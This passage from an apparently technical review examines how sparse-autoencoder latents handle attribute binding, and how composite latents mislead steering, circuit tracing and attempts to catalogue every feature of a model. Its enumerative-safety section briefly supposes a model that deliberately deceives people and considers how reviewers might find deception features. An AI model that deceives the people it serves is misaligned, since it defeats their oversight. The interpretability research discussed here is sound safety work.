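For each entity, relation, payload and pair, the team then looked for the latent that identified it best. They scored each latent by F1, which combines precision (the share of the latent's firings that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases on which it fires). A perfect latent scores 1.

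| Target | Activations | Mean F1 of the best latent |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Address head | 0.585 |
| Relation | Address head | 0.778 |
| Payload | Residual stream | 0.958 |
| Entity and relation together | Residual stream | 0.195 |

Because the address is a sum, a good dictionary shouldn't have clean latents for the joint address, though the workshop abstract emphasises that the SAEs had none. Suppose the 1,000 pairs come from 100 entities and ten relations, all equally common, as the figures suggest. A perfect "Alice" latent fires for all ten of Alice's addresses, so as a detector of one of them it has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.1, which gives an F1 of 0.18. A perfectly factored dictionary would therefore score about 0.18 on the joint address, close to the 0.195 the team measured.

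The probe's perfect accuracy on the joint address is not evidence that each pair has its own unit either, because a probe can decode the pair from the sum of two separate vectors, one for each member of the pair.

The low score for entities is a better reason for concern. One possible cause is partial composites, which are latents that fire for an entity only in certain relations. If such a latent fired for only 41% of an entity's facts, its F1 would be 0.58 even if it never fired for another entity. Latents that respond to several entities could produce the same score.

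The SAE's settings may also have contributed. Apart from the shared mean, each address contains two features, but the SAE used eight latents on average. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found in toy models that too high an L0 makes some latents mix features. Training the same SAE with two active latents would help show whether additive binding is hard for SAEs or whether this one had an L0 that was too high.

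### Tags in language models

Feng and Steinhardt tested their proposal on LLaMA-30B, a language model from Meta, using texts in which two people live in the capitals of different countries, such as Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They estimated the difference between the second country's tag and the first's by averaging over 500 samples. They added this difference to the activations for the first country and subtracted it from those for the second, which should swap the two countries' tags.

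The model's accuracy on the original facts fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, as expected if the countries had changed places. Exchanging the names' tags as well restored accuracy to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect. Changing the apparent positions of the two names also made little difference, so the tags are not just the tokens' positions.

These results partly answer Wattenberg and Viégas's worry about random tags, because averaging over many texts can work only if the tags are similar in each. Tags also carried over between tasks. In texts about three people, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags with ones estimated from texts about coloured shapes. Accuracy was 71%, compared with 30% when the tags were removed without replacement and 88% with tags from the original task. A dictionary might therefore learn a latent for each tag, but the study did not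 involve SAEs.

Feng and Steinhardt also found an exception in a multiple-choice task that listed the labels and options before the question. A fine-tuned model stored each label and its option together at the end of the option's text. Copying the activations of the last two tokens from one prompt to another almost completely changed which label the model chose, although those two tokens were the same in both prompts. An SAE could easily learn a composite such as "option A, negative" from these activations. The experiment doesn't show whether the model adds the label to the option or gives each combination its own direction.

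### Longer lists and more relations

Order alone is not enough in longer lists. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied how nine language models retrieve one item from lists of up to 20 groups, such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam". They designed pairs of prompts for which three possible mechanisms would give different answers, and copied the last token's activation from one prompt to the other.

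A *positional* mechanism finds the answer by its group's place in the list, a *lexical* one by the word in the question that belongs to the same group, and a *reflexive* one by a pointer to the answer itself. The positional mechanism dominated at the start and end of the list but accounted for about 20% of the behaviour in the middle. A simple formula that combined all three matched Gemma 2 2B's output probabilities with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. Position alone reached 0.44, which is worse than guessing uniformly.

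The lexical mechanism can find what Ann loves only if information about "Ann" has already reached the token "ale". This resembles additive binding, and it should produce echoes, with one latent for a mention of Ann and another for something that belongs to her. Gur-Arieh and colleagues didn't look for these latents.

In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) describe the closest match in a large model to the toy model's address. They gave Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B short texts with several entities and several relations, such as where a table was made and where a brush was designed. At the token for each answer, they found a plane in activation space in which one axis gives the entity's place in the text (first, second and so on) and the other gives the relation's place. Disturbing activations along this plane reduced accuracy sharply,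 while doing so along random directions had little effect. Moving an activation along one axis steered the model towards the answer for the next entity or relation.

This address, like the toy model's, has separate parts for the entity and the relation, but it uses their order in the text instead of their identities. The interventions are more persuasive than the tidy grid because the method searched for directions that predict order.

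A grid like this could also lead an SAE to learn composites. With four entities and four relations, an SAE might learn 16 latents, one for each pair, such as "second entity, third relation", although the network uses two coordinates. These latents would be artifacts of the SAE's dictionary rather than units of the model.

There is less evidence that language models store products in their activations. Experiments in *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (Knittel, Gangavarapu and colleagues) suggest that GPT-2 uses operations similar to those of vector symbolic architectures, the family of methods that includes outer-product binding. However, a transformer has less need to store products, because attention multiplies the contents of two tokens whenever it compares them. Each token can therefore keep an additive code, which attention combines with another token's code during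 the comparison.

### Image models with one vector per scene

CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images to captions, turns each image and each caption into a single vector. That vector has no separate tokens to keep objects apart, so directions that each represent an attribute-object pair would be more useful there.

CLIP often fails to match colours with the right objects. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) tested CLIP on images of two objects, pairing each image with a correct caption and one that swapped the objects' attributes. CLIP chose the correct caption 50 to 56% of the time, where chance is 50%. Yet linear probes trained on image vectors alone identified a given object's attribute with 95 to 99% accuracy, and probes trained on caption vectors did slightly better.

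A probe could score about 50% by guessing between the two colours in the scene, so that is a fairer baseline than the 12% chance level Koishigarina and colleagues list for eight possible colours. The probes did very well even against the 50% baseline.

Slots alone can't explain this result. If a cube can be in either slot, a linear probe for its colour would have to read the first slot in some scenes and the second in others, which it can't do with fixed weights. CLIP's vectors must therefore contain something closer to pair directions.

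Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, found that a sum of one vector per object explained 90 to 92% of the variance in CLIP's caption vectors and 75 to 84% in its image vectors. Subtracting one object's vector and adding another's gave nearly the same result as encoding the edited scene. Each object vector was in turn roughly the sum of a colour vector, a shape vector and so on. It can't be exactly that sum, because a scene with a red cube and a blue sphere would then have the same vector as one with a blue cube and a red sphere. The information about which attribute belongs to which object must be in the difference between the object vectors and these sums.

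That remainder follows no simple rule. Uselis and colleagues found that a small neural network could not predict CLIP's object vectors from the objects' attributes, and they conclude that CLIP has in effect memorised individual combinations. They think images and captions fail to match because each encoder has memorised combinations in its own way. A "blue square" latent in a dictionary trained on CLIP could be partly right, since CLIP has some information specific to that pair.

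Uselis and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch on artificial scenes. With enough combinations in the training data, these models handled new combinations correctly by multiplying attribute representations instead of only adding them. This is the best evidence so far that training can produce something like outer-product binding. Nobody has reported whether an SAE trained on these models would learn the pairs.

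Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found a different result in vision transformers, which split an image into patches with one token each. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* measures binding as the number of bits an activation contains about which objects are present. If "blue square and red circle" and "red square and blue circle" are equally likely, a list of features gives zero bits about which scene it is, while a code with perfect binding gives one bit. The token that summarises the whole image held less than half of the binding information, mostly in a form that only a quadratic probe could read. The patch tokens together held nearly all of it.

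A quadratic probe can multiply two measurements, such as "blue in the first slot" and "square in the first slot". If the network had a direction for each pair, a linear probe would be enough, so this result suggests that it uses slots or tags. This doesn't directly contradict the CLIP result, which concerned the attribute of a known object in scenes with only two objects.

Models that keep tokens separate also use tags. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) divides each image patch's activation into a part for its features and a part that indicates which other patches belong to the same object. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) found that vision-language models use an object's location in the image as its tag. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that these location signals came mainly from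 the vision encoder and that amplifying them corrected binding errors.

### Which latents to expect

| Mechanism | Effect on a dictionary | Where researchers have found it |
|---|---|---|
| Additive binding | Duplicates of the same feature | Toy fact-lookup model; probably lexical retrieval in language models |
| Outer products | Correct latents for common pairs, none for rare ones | Small transformers trained on artificial scenes |
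| Tags reused in order | A few latents for places in the order | Language models; similar tags in vision models |
| Tags chosen afresh for each text | No interpretable latent for the binding | Not found |
| Relative strength | No additional latents; the binding is in how strongly they fire | Toy model of ordered pairs |

A latent for each pair is the right description of a network only if the network binds attributes with outer products. The evidence for outer products comes mainly from models that compress a scene into one vector, while language models mostly seem to use tags and sums. The need for binding therefore makes it hard to justify a "blue square" latent at the token "square" in a language model. The red circle is at another token, so adding "blue" to "square" is enough to distinguish the objects.

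## What goes wrong when composite latents are used for steering and circuit analysis?

In *steering*, researchers change a network's behaviour by adding a multiple of a latent's decoder direction to the activations while the model runs, or by fixing the latent at a chosen value. In circuit analysis, they trace how latents in one layer affect latents in later layers and, eventually, the output. A composite latent can cause errors in both, even if it reconstructs the activations perfectly.

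### Adding and removing blue

Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes as perpendicular unit vectors, with no separate directions for their combinations. In a factored dictionary, steering with the "blue" latent adds only blue. A composite dictionary has no "blue" latent, only latents for combinations such as "blue square", whose direction is $(d_{\text{blue}} + d_{\text{square}})/\sqrt2$. Using this latent to add one unit of blue also adds one unit of square.

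Mixing several composites can reduce the damage.

| Direction, scaled to add one unit of blue | Side effects | Cosine with pure blue |
|---|---|---|
| "Blue square" | Adds 1 of square | 0.71 |
| Average of the three blue composites | Adds 0.33 of each shape | 0.87 |
| "Blue square" minus "red square" | Removes 1 of red | 0.71 |
| Closest mix of all nine composites | Adds 0.2 of each shape, removes 0.2 of red and of green | 0.91 |

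No mix gives pure blue. Every composite contains as much shape as colour, so if the shapes in a mix add up to zero, the colours do too. (If the SAE's decoder bias supplies the average object, the latents describe only departures from it. The three shapes then sum to zero, and averaging the blue composites does leave colour alone.)

The cosine is a poor guide to which mix of latents to steer with. Subtracting "red square" from "blue square" gives no higher a cosine than "blue square" alone, but it leaves the shape unchanged and is exactly the right change for turning a red object blue. The average of the blue composites adds some shape, but a third of a unit of square is less likely than a whole unit to activate a later neuron that has a threshold.

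Removing blue is harder. In a factored dictionary, switching off "blue" leaves "square" unchanged. In the composite dictionary, switching off "blue square" affects only blue squares. Removing blue everywhere means switching off all three blue latents, which also removes the shape of every blue object. Another option is to remove the activation's component along the average of the three blue composites. For a blue square, this removes all of the blue and a third of the square, and leaves −0.33 each of circle and triangle.

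Steering with latents performs poorly in practice, but composites may not be the main reason. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that SAE latents scored 0.165 on a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, while difference-in-means scored 0.239. Difference-in-means subtracts the average activation without a concept from the average with it. Like subtracting "red square", this cancels shape, provided that each shape is equally common among blue and non-blue objects. However, when Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) chose latents with supervision instead of automated labels, steering with them came close to the benchmark's finetuning reference but stayed below prompting. Much of the poor performance therefore came from picking the wrong latents. The benchmark also checks for a general loss of capability but not for unwanted concepts, so it could easily miss an added square.

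*AlignSAE* (2025) used supervision to give each of six concepts its own latent. Steering with these latents changed the content of the text and left its fluency about the same. That is encouraging, but stable fluency is only weak evidence that steering towards one concept left the others unchanged.

### Editing one name in a sentence

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) tested whether SAEs can be used to change one attribute without changing the others. It used a task that earlier researchers had studied in detail in GPT-2 Small, in which the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary".

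They described each sentence by three attributes, which the earlier work had found to matter to the model: the name that should come next, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. For each value of each attribute, such as "the next name is Mary", they averaged the activations over sentences with that value and subtracted the overall average. An activation is then approximately

$$\text{overall average} + u_{\text{next name}} + u_{\text{repeated name}} + u_{\text{order}}$$

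To change Mary to another name, Makelov and colleagues subtracted a supervised vector for Mary and added the one for the other name. They counted an edit as accurate if the model then predicted the same word as it did with the real activation from a sentence containing the new name. These edits were the benchmark for SAE edits, which could remove one latent and add another.

A fully composite dictionary could pass this test without separating the three attributes. If it had a latent for every combination of them, swapping one latent for another would replace the whole description. Makelov and colleagues estimate that this would take about 100,000 latents, whereas representing the attributes separately takes 434 for the 216 names in the dataset. To detect composite latents, they also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed. If the attributes have separate latents and contribute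 equally, changing a name removes a third of the reconstruction, while in the composite dictionary it removes all of it.

SAEs with an ordinary L1 penalty reconstructed the activations well enough for the model to do the task but were markedly worse than the supervised vectors at editing. L1 SAEs trained on ordinary web text did worse still. TopK SAEs came close to the supervised vectors, as did gated SAEs to a lesser extent. However, the TopK SAEs had the advantage of training only on sentences from this task and using exactly three active latents, the same as the number of attributes. In a second task, on a small model trained on children's stories, TopK SAEs trained on the same stories could not match the supervised edits even when Makelov and colleagues changed eight latents.

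These failures don't show that the SAEs had learned composites. Most of the task-specific SAEs had 1,024 latents, far too few to give every combination its own latent. Makelov and colleagues thought their latents mostly resembled units for small, overlapping groups of names, so that several latents together identified a name. In one attention head, the SAEs had latents for most of the possible next names but for at most 10% of the repeated names, whose vectors were smaller. If an attribute has no latents, researchers can't edit it through the dictionary, whether or not the dictionary contains composites.

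Makelov and colleagues also built a supervised dictionary of partial composites, with one vector for each pairing of a name with an order. It was nearly equivalent to the original. Across groups of heads, the separate attributes accounted for 91 to 100% of the variance in its reconstructions, so name and order combine almost by addition. Each paired vector was roughly the name's vector plus half of the order's. Replacing one name with another therefore works well even here, because the order cancels, but changing the order requires replacing the vectors for both names.

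### Vectors that predict and vectors that control

A direction that reliably indicates a property may still be the wrong one for changing it. Wattenberg and Viégas call this a *predict/control discrepancy* and show how it could arise from echo features, the duplicate directions that additive binding creates.

In their example, an attention layer copies information from each token to the next and multiplies it by a matrix $A$ on the way. If $v$ is the direction for toxic content, then $v$ means that the current token is toxic and $Av$ means that the previous one was. Suppose someone trains a probe on the last token of many prompts, and that token is always a harmless word such as "the". The probe can detect toxicity only through $Av$. But the toxicity of the next word may depend more on $v$, in which case subtracting $Av$ does little. The best intervention is probably

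$$t - c_1 v - c_2 Av$$

with different values of $c_1$ and $c_2$, which one has to find by experiment. Wattenberg and Viégas describe the example as speculative, though they cite several studies in which the best vectors for prediction and for steering did differ.

Composites can produce the same kind of gap without echoes. In the earlier dictionary with latents for blue alone, square alone and the pair, the "blue alone" latent is ideal for steering toward blue but detects blue poorly, since it stays off for every blue square. The pair latent is active only for blue objects, but steering with it also adds a square. A researcher who chooses latents by how well their activity matches a concept could therefore overlook the best one for steering, particularly if most blue objects in the test data are squares.

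### One rule or three stored cases?

Suppose a later unit depends only on "blue". With a factored dictionary, the unit has one incoming connection, from the "blue" latent. With a composite dictionary, it has three, from "blue circle", "blue square" and "blue triangle", each with a weight of 0.71.

Researchers often study circuits one prompt at a time and draw only the latents active on that prompt. For a blue square, the composite fires at 1.41 and supplies the unit's entire input, $1.41 \times 0.71 = 1$. The graph then has a single arrow, from "blue square", and a reader would naturally conclude that the shape matters.

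Switching off the "blue square" latent can seem to confirm the graph even if the downstream unit responds only to blue. The unit stops responding because switching off the latent also removes the blue. A better test changes the shape and keeps the colour. If the unit responds just as strongly to "blue circle" as to "blue square", the shape was irrelevant.

The network has one rule about blue things, but someone who draws a graph for each shape gets three graphs with three different latents and could easily conclude that the network has memorised three separate facts. The two accounts lead to different predictions for a blue hexagon, because only the rule covers that case.

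Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, produced this kind of error in a transcoder trained to imitate a layer that takes the absolute value of each number in a list separately. On varied data, the transcoder learned almost exactly the right latents, one for positive values and one for negative values at each position. Olah then made 5% of the data a single repeated input, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder learned an extra latent that fired for this input and produced all three outputs at once, and the latents for the separate positions shifted so that they no longer fired on that input.

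The original layer does nothing special with the repeated input, so the transcoder had memorised a case where the layer applies a general rule. How much it memorised depended on how often the input was repeated multiplied by how strongly training rewarded sparsity. This matches the estimate for composites in SAEs, where the reduction in training loss is also proportional to both.

The transcoder's outputs for the repeated input are correct, but they respond incorrectly when one input changes slightly. In the real layer, the first output depends only on the first input, but in the transcoder it also depended on the second and third. Changing one number at a time is the same test as changing the shape of a blue object. Olah presents the work as very preliminary, but the mechanism is simple enough that similar errors seem likely in larger transcoders.

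### Circuit graphs of a production model

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) presents such graphs for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The graphs are based on a cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent reads from one layer and helps predict the outputs of that layer and later ones.

Many transcoder latents made the model more likely to produce a particular word. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and looked for a latent active on all of them, but each latent fired on only some. Latents in larger transcoders tended to be less general. A graph of any one prompt would therefore show a narrow latent where the model may have a general "say 'during'" feature. Ameisen and colleagues attribute this to feature splitting. The narrow latents could also be composites of "say 'during'" and a context, but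 the experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations.

One remedy is to group latents by hand into *supernodes*. In one prompt, three latents responded to "Digital" in different contexts, but the acronym the model was writing depended only on the word starting with D, so the researchers treated the three as one. Grouping takes a lot of work and probably loses information. It also makes it hard to see whether a mechanism is the same across prompts, since different members of a group may be active each time.

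*LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* automates the grouping by giving descriptions of the latents to a language model. On questions that require an intermediate fact, the method found a group for that fact in 97 of 100 prompts. Composites are hard for any such method to group, because "blue square" belongs with the blue latents in one circuit and with the square latents in another. The right grouping depends on how later units use the latent, which its description may not reveal.

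### Do the effects of latents add up?

People who steer with several latents, or use several to explain an output, usually assume that the latents' joint effect is the sum of their separate effects. Ma and colleagues tested this assumption in Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on six behaviours, including copying a name, making a verb agree with its subject and recalling a fact.

For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents at one layer and removed random subsets of them. They left everything else in the activation as it was, including the part that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Then they let the model continue and recorded a score, usually how strongly it preferred the right answer to a wrong one. They did this for 384 of the 65,536 possible subsets. On 256 of these, they fitted a sum with one effect $\theta_i$ for each latent kept in the subset $S$:

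$$\text{score}(S) \approx \theta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \theta_i$$

Ma and colleagues used the remaining 128 subsets to test how well the sum predicted new cases. They call the share of variance the sum doesn't explain the *SAE Additivity Residual*. A residual of 0.05 means that adding up the separate effects accounts for 95% of the variance.

In the 18 combinations of model and behaviour, the typical residual was between 0.015 and 0.082, so the sum was a good approximation. The sum still predicted the wrong direction of change for 5 to 13% of the subsets. Adding a term for each of the 120 pairs of latents improved the predictions in every case and raised the average rank correlation with the true scores from 0.978 to 0.996.

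Ma and colleagues also replaced the 16 contributions with random mixtures that spanned the same space and had the same total. The latents had a lower residual than the mixtures in all 18 comparisons. For verb agreement in Mistral, the residual was 0.022 for the latents and 0.120 for the mixtures, but for comparing numbers in the same model, the two were almost equal. So the directions SAEs learn are usually better units for adding up effects than arbitrary directions.

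Adding up individual effects was much less reliable for steering. Ma and colleagues took 16 published steering directions for Llama, each for a different layer, and measured accuracy on 1,400 exam questions under 1,024 combinations of them. The sum of individual effects left 64% of the variance unexplained, and including pairwise effects reduced this to 39%. One likely reason is that steering at an early layer changes the activations that steering at later layers acts on. Accuracy also changes in jumps, when an answer flips from right to wrong. Including pairwise effects made the ranking of combinations worse in four of the 14 subjects, among them law and mathematics.

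### Composites, overlap and nonlinear layers

A low residual doesn't show that the latents are the right parts. Ma and colleagues prove that if the rest of the network is affine (it only takes weighted sums and adds constants), the residual is zero for any set of latents. A composite dictionary would get a perfect score, even though steering with its "blue square" latent would still add a square along with blue.

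A composite latent can even hide an interaction between features. Suppose a later neuron fires only for blue squares, as $\text{ReLU}(x_{\text{blue}} + x_{\text{square}} - 1)$ does. If blue and square have separate latents, the best additive fit across their four subsets leaves a third of the variance in the neuron's output unexplained. If a single latent represents blue squares, it predicts the output exactly and the residual is zero. The residual therefore measures how simply the chosen latents predict the output, not whether they are atomic.

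The residual was also usually smaller at later layers, falling in eight of nine comparisons. For factual recall in Mistral, it fell from 0.27 at layer 8 to 0.06 at layer 24. The random mixtures showed the same trend, so part of the drop must come from later layers having less computation after them, not from better latents.

Changing the strength of an intervention helps to separate the two kinds of error. At half strength, a "blue square" latent adds half as much blue and half as much square, so the ratio stays the same. If the later layers respond smoothly, halving two interventions roughly halves their separate effects but cuts the interaction between them to about a quarter. Ma and colleagues found that halving the removed contributions lowered the residual in eight of nine cases, as one would expect from nonlinear layers.

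Superposition is a third source of side effects. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) points out that steering one concept also affects others whose directions overlap with it. This happens even with a perfectly factored dictionary, and steering more weakly again leaves the ratio of side effect to intended effect unchanged. But the side effect may be much smaller than with a composite latent. If "blue" and another feature have a cosine similarity of 0.1, adding one unit of "blue" looks like adding 0.1 units of the other feature, whereas the composite adds a whole unit of "square".

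Circuit graphs also have problems that composites don't explain. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a toy model that a cross-layer transcoder can replace a multi-step chain with a sum of one-step routes that gives the same behaviour. The arrows between latents would then be wrong even if the latents at each layer were right.

### When a composite is the better handle

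With a composite latent for blue squares, a researcher can add a blue square by adjusting one latent instead of balancing two. The composite also makes narrow edits easier. It activates only for blue squares, so switching it off doesn't affect blue circles or red squares. With separate latents for blue and square, the researcher would need an extra rule to intervene only when both are active.

In circuit analysis, a composite is the right unit when the network computes the combination. Ameisen and colleagues found an example in how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Some latents responded to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and these fed latents for a sum ending in 5. A weighted sum of features for the individual digits can't detect a sum ending in 5 in one step, because a unit that fires for both 1+4 and 2+3 must also wrongly fire for 1+3 or 2+4. The network therefore needs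 an intermediate step for particular pairs of digits, and a dictionary with only "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" would leave that step out.

Interventions supported this account. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the latents for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. Pushing the latents for the pair below zero spread the answer over a range of about five. The pair was still hard to recognise from ordinary text. The researchers at first thought one of these latents represented a sum ending in 5, because that usually came next.

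## Can a model's features be listed or counted from its latents?

One hope is that sparse autoencoders will produce a complete list of what a network represents, which people could then check entry by entry. Elhage and colleagues argued that such a list would matter for safety because no finite set of test prompts can give confidence that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive someone. With every feature listed, people could make claims about all of them at once, and perhaps catch dangers that nobody had thought to test for.

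They also argued that a deception feature is not alarming in itself, because a model that represents the world has to represent deception. A more useful claim would be that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits, but it would still have to cover every deception feature.

Smith calls this strategy "enumerative safety" and argues against it in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*. Smith thinks much of its appeal comes from the success of scaling in machine learning. If a dictionary with a million latents leaves things out, the natural response is to train a larger one. But the larger dictionary's extra latents can also be combinations of features the smaller one already had.

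### Forty values or ten thousand combinations

Suppose every object has a colour, a shape, a size and a material. Each attribute has ten equally common values, and the attributes vary independently.

| Each latent stands for | Entries in a full list | Frequency of each | Entries that include "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One value | 40 | 1 in 10 | 1 |
| Two values | 600 | 1 in 100 | 30 |
| Three values | 4,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 300 |
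| All four values | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |

A dictionary could also mix these levels, so there are 14,640 possible entries for a network with 40 features.

The longest list makes safety checks much harder. If the value of interest were "deceptive" rather than "blue", a reviewer with that list would have to assess 1,000 latents, where a list with a separate latent for each value would require assessing only one. A reviewer who judged each latent correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 1,000 right about once in 23,000 attempts.

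The repetition matters less if the goal is only to identify the parts. A random sample of 80 entries would almost certainly include all 40 values, though the labels would have to mention all four attributes.

The short list has a different weakness, because a danger can come from a combination of features. *Position* lists "Dangers of Bleach and Ammonia" as an example of a concept that researchers have found with sparse dictionaries. Both are ordinary cleaning products, but mixing them releases toxic gas. A reviewer could approve separate entries for bleach and ammonia and miss the hazard. Checking every pair is not practical, since a million features form about 500 billion pairs. Even a reviewer with a perfect list of separate features would therefore still need to know how the network combines them.

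### Combinations too rare to list

A composite dictionary includes only some combinations, mostly common ones. Suppose an SAE needs 1,000 examples to learn a latent. In the example above, each value would appear 1,000 times in about 10,000 inputs, but each full combination would take about 10 million inputs to appear that often.

Unequal frequencies make this worse. If the rarest value of each attribute occurs in 1% of inputs, it appears 150,000 times in 15 million inputs. An object with all four of the rarest values occurs once in 100 million inputs, so it probably never appears among the 15 million. The dictionary could have thousands of entries for ordinary objects and none for the rarest, which a safety reviewer may most need to see.

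*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026, first released in 2024), a study of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, measured how common a concept must be to get its own latent. The researchers searched three dictionaries for latents matching chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 examples of each. A concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of latents in use. The largest dictionary had 34 million latents, of which about 12 million were in use. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion latents in use to have an even chance of getting its own.

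The rule comes from concepts that a single word can name, so it is only a rough guide to combinations such as Wattenberg and Viégas's example, "inspiring architecture". If "inspiring" and "architecture" each occurred in one token out of 10,000, independently of each other, then by this rule the largest dictionary would easily learn both. It would not have a separate latent for the combination, which would occur only once in 100 million tokens.

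A dictionary can contain information about a concept even if it has no latent for that concept. *Scaling Monosemanticity* gives the example of New York City, which could be identified by combining a latent for "large non-capital city" with another for "in New York state".

Composites can also fill such a gap. If the latent for one of the 10,000 objects above is removed, four other latents that each match the object on three of its four attributes can together rebuild 90% of the activation's squared length. The object then has no entry in the list, and all four active entries describe something else, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that a list is complete.

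### Funes and his numbers

Smith compares an ever-growing catalogue of latents to the number system in Jorge Luis Borges's story *Funes the Memorious*. Funes has a perfect memory but can't think abstractly. He gives every number its own name, such as "Olimar" or "the Whale", and can't understand the narrator's objection that this is the opposite of a number system.

The comparison fits composites closely because a four-digit number has four places with ten possible digits each, just as the objects above have four attributes with ten possible values each. Ordinary notation needs only ten digits and a rule about places, while Funes needs 10,000 names. Anyone who knows the notation can write a number they have never seen and tell from its last digit whether it is even, but Funes has to remember separately which names belong to even numbers.

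Smith's larger complaint is that a catalogue of latents can be very precise without describing how the network uses them. Smith studied how small language models handle relative clauses, where the verb must agree with a noun several words earlier. The network seemed to use several latents to track whether the noun was singular or plural. But many of these latents appeared to have narrower meanings in the texts that activated them most strongly. A catalogue based on those texts would list the narrow meanings and omit the latents' shared function. Some of these latents may be composites of grammatical number and a context, but Smith did not test this.

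Other features might not correspond to anything in the text. For example, a network might have something like the counter a program uses to repeat a step ten times, which makes no sense outside the computation it belongs to. Even a clear label like "Arabic" can leave out whether the latent responds only to the alphabet or also to grammar, and how the network recognises either.

Smith also doubts that a network has a feature for every piece of information it can use. The chess program AlphaZero may choose one move over another by searching through many possible continuations, without storing the reasons anywhere. Smith would be surprised to find a literal search of this kind inside a language model, so the example shows only what is possible. Still, it suggests another way to interpret a result from Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could name every London borough, but researchers found latents for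 only about 60% of them, which they took as a sign that many features remained undiscovered. Combinations of existing latents might identify the other boroughs, or the model might name some of them without a feature for each.

The idea of a basic list also matters in the philosophy of language. In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) considers whether SAE latents could form a basic lexicon from which a model builds the meanings of words, so that "king" combines features such as "masculine" and "royal". Grindrod instead defends the view that words get their meanings from their relations to one another. A basic lexicon should be smaller than the vocabulary it explains, but a dictionary with tens of millions of latents has more entries than English has words, so many of them could be non-basic.

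### Do larger dictionaries keep the same entries?

Real dictionaries are less extreme than Funes's system. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the decoder directions in the dictionaries with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger dictionary. We would expect far fewer matches if larger dictionaries simply replaced parts with combinations.

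The matching threshold was a cosine similarity of 0.7, low enough for "blue" to match "blue square". Peng and colleagues also compared when latents fired, requiring a correlation of at least 0.7. In the example with three colours and three shapes, the "blue" and "blue square" latents would fail this test because their correlation is only about 0.5. By this test, 60% of latents persisted in one model and 66% in the other, which is better evidence against wholesale replacement.

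They explain the result with a theory in which larger dictionaries recover more of a fixed set of features, starting with the most common. In this theory, composites appear when a dictionary has too few latents or is allowed to use too few at once. They found one example among latents for words beginning with "a". A small dictionary had one latent for the whole group. A medium-sized one had latents that mixed "begins with a" with a particular second letter, and the largest again had a general latent alongside the specific ones. However, they treated the largest dictionary's latents as the basic units when deciding what counted as a mixture, so this analysis can't show whether those latents are composites themselves.

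Even if the theory is right, dictionaries capture common features before rare ones. The theory's main theorem guarantees recovery only for features that are common enough compared with all the features beyond the dictionary's capacity combined. If frequency falls with the square of a feature's rank, doubling the number of guaranteed features may take four times as many latents. SAEs did much better than this in simulations. But nobody knows how many features the two embedding models have, so nobody can tell what share of them 131,072 latents cover.

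The list also depends on the training texts. When Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of the same size on different collections of text, between 26% and 59% of the directions matched.

### Searching for something unexpected

An incomplete catalogue can still be useful. *Position*, which shares three authors with the study by Peng and colleagues, argues that SAEs are most valuable when researchers don't know which concept they are looking for.

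For example, a researcher may want to know what makes people click on a headline. An SAE trained on vectors for the headlines supplies thousands of candidate concepts. The researcher picks the latents that best predict clicks and has a language model describe them, then labels the headlines directly for each described concept and tests whether it predicts clicks. This test uses the new labels rather than the latent, so it does little harm if the latent sometimes failed to fire. In one comparison, this approach produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an SAE, and people rated them as more helpful.

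Researchers have used a similar approach to study the human ratings that companies use to train chatbots. They found that raters in some datasets often preferred toxic responses and tended to give lower ratings to responses that emphasised environmental sustainability. These findings don't depend on the dictionary capturing every feature.

Composites can help in this kind of search. If people click on headlines about blue squares but not on those about other blue things or other squares, a "blue square" latent matches the pattern directly. But composites can also hide a simple effect. In a collection of 100,000 objects with the four attributes above, about 10,000 are blue, while each full combination appears about ten times. Suppose being blue raises some outcome by a tenth of a standard deviation. With a "blue" latent, the effect is about ten times the standard error and easy to detect.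 With a latent for one full combination that includes blue, the effect is only about a third of the standard error, and the researcher would almost certainly miss it.

Leask and colleagues therefore recommend trying dictionaries of several widths and choosing the one that suits the task. They are unsure whether a single correct set of units exists. Choosing by results works for discovery, because the researcher can check each finding independently, but it works less well for a safety guarantee, where the worry is concepts missing from every dictionary.

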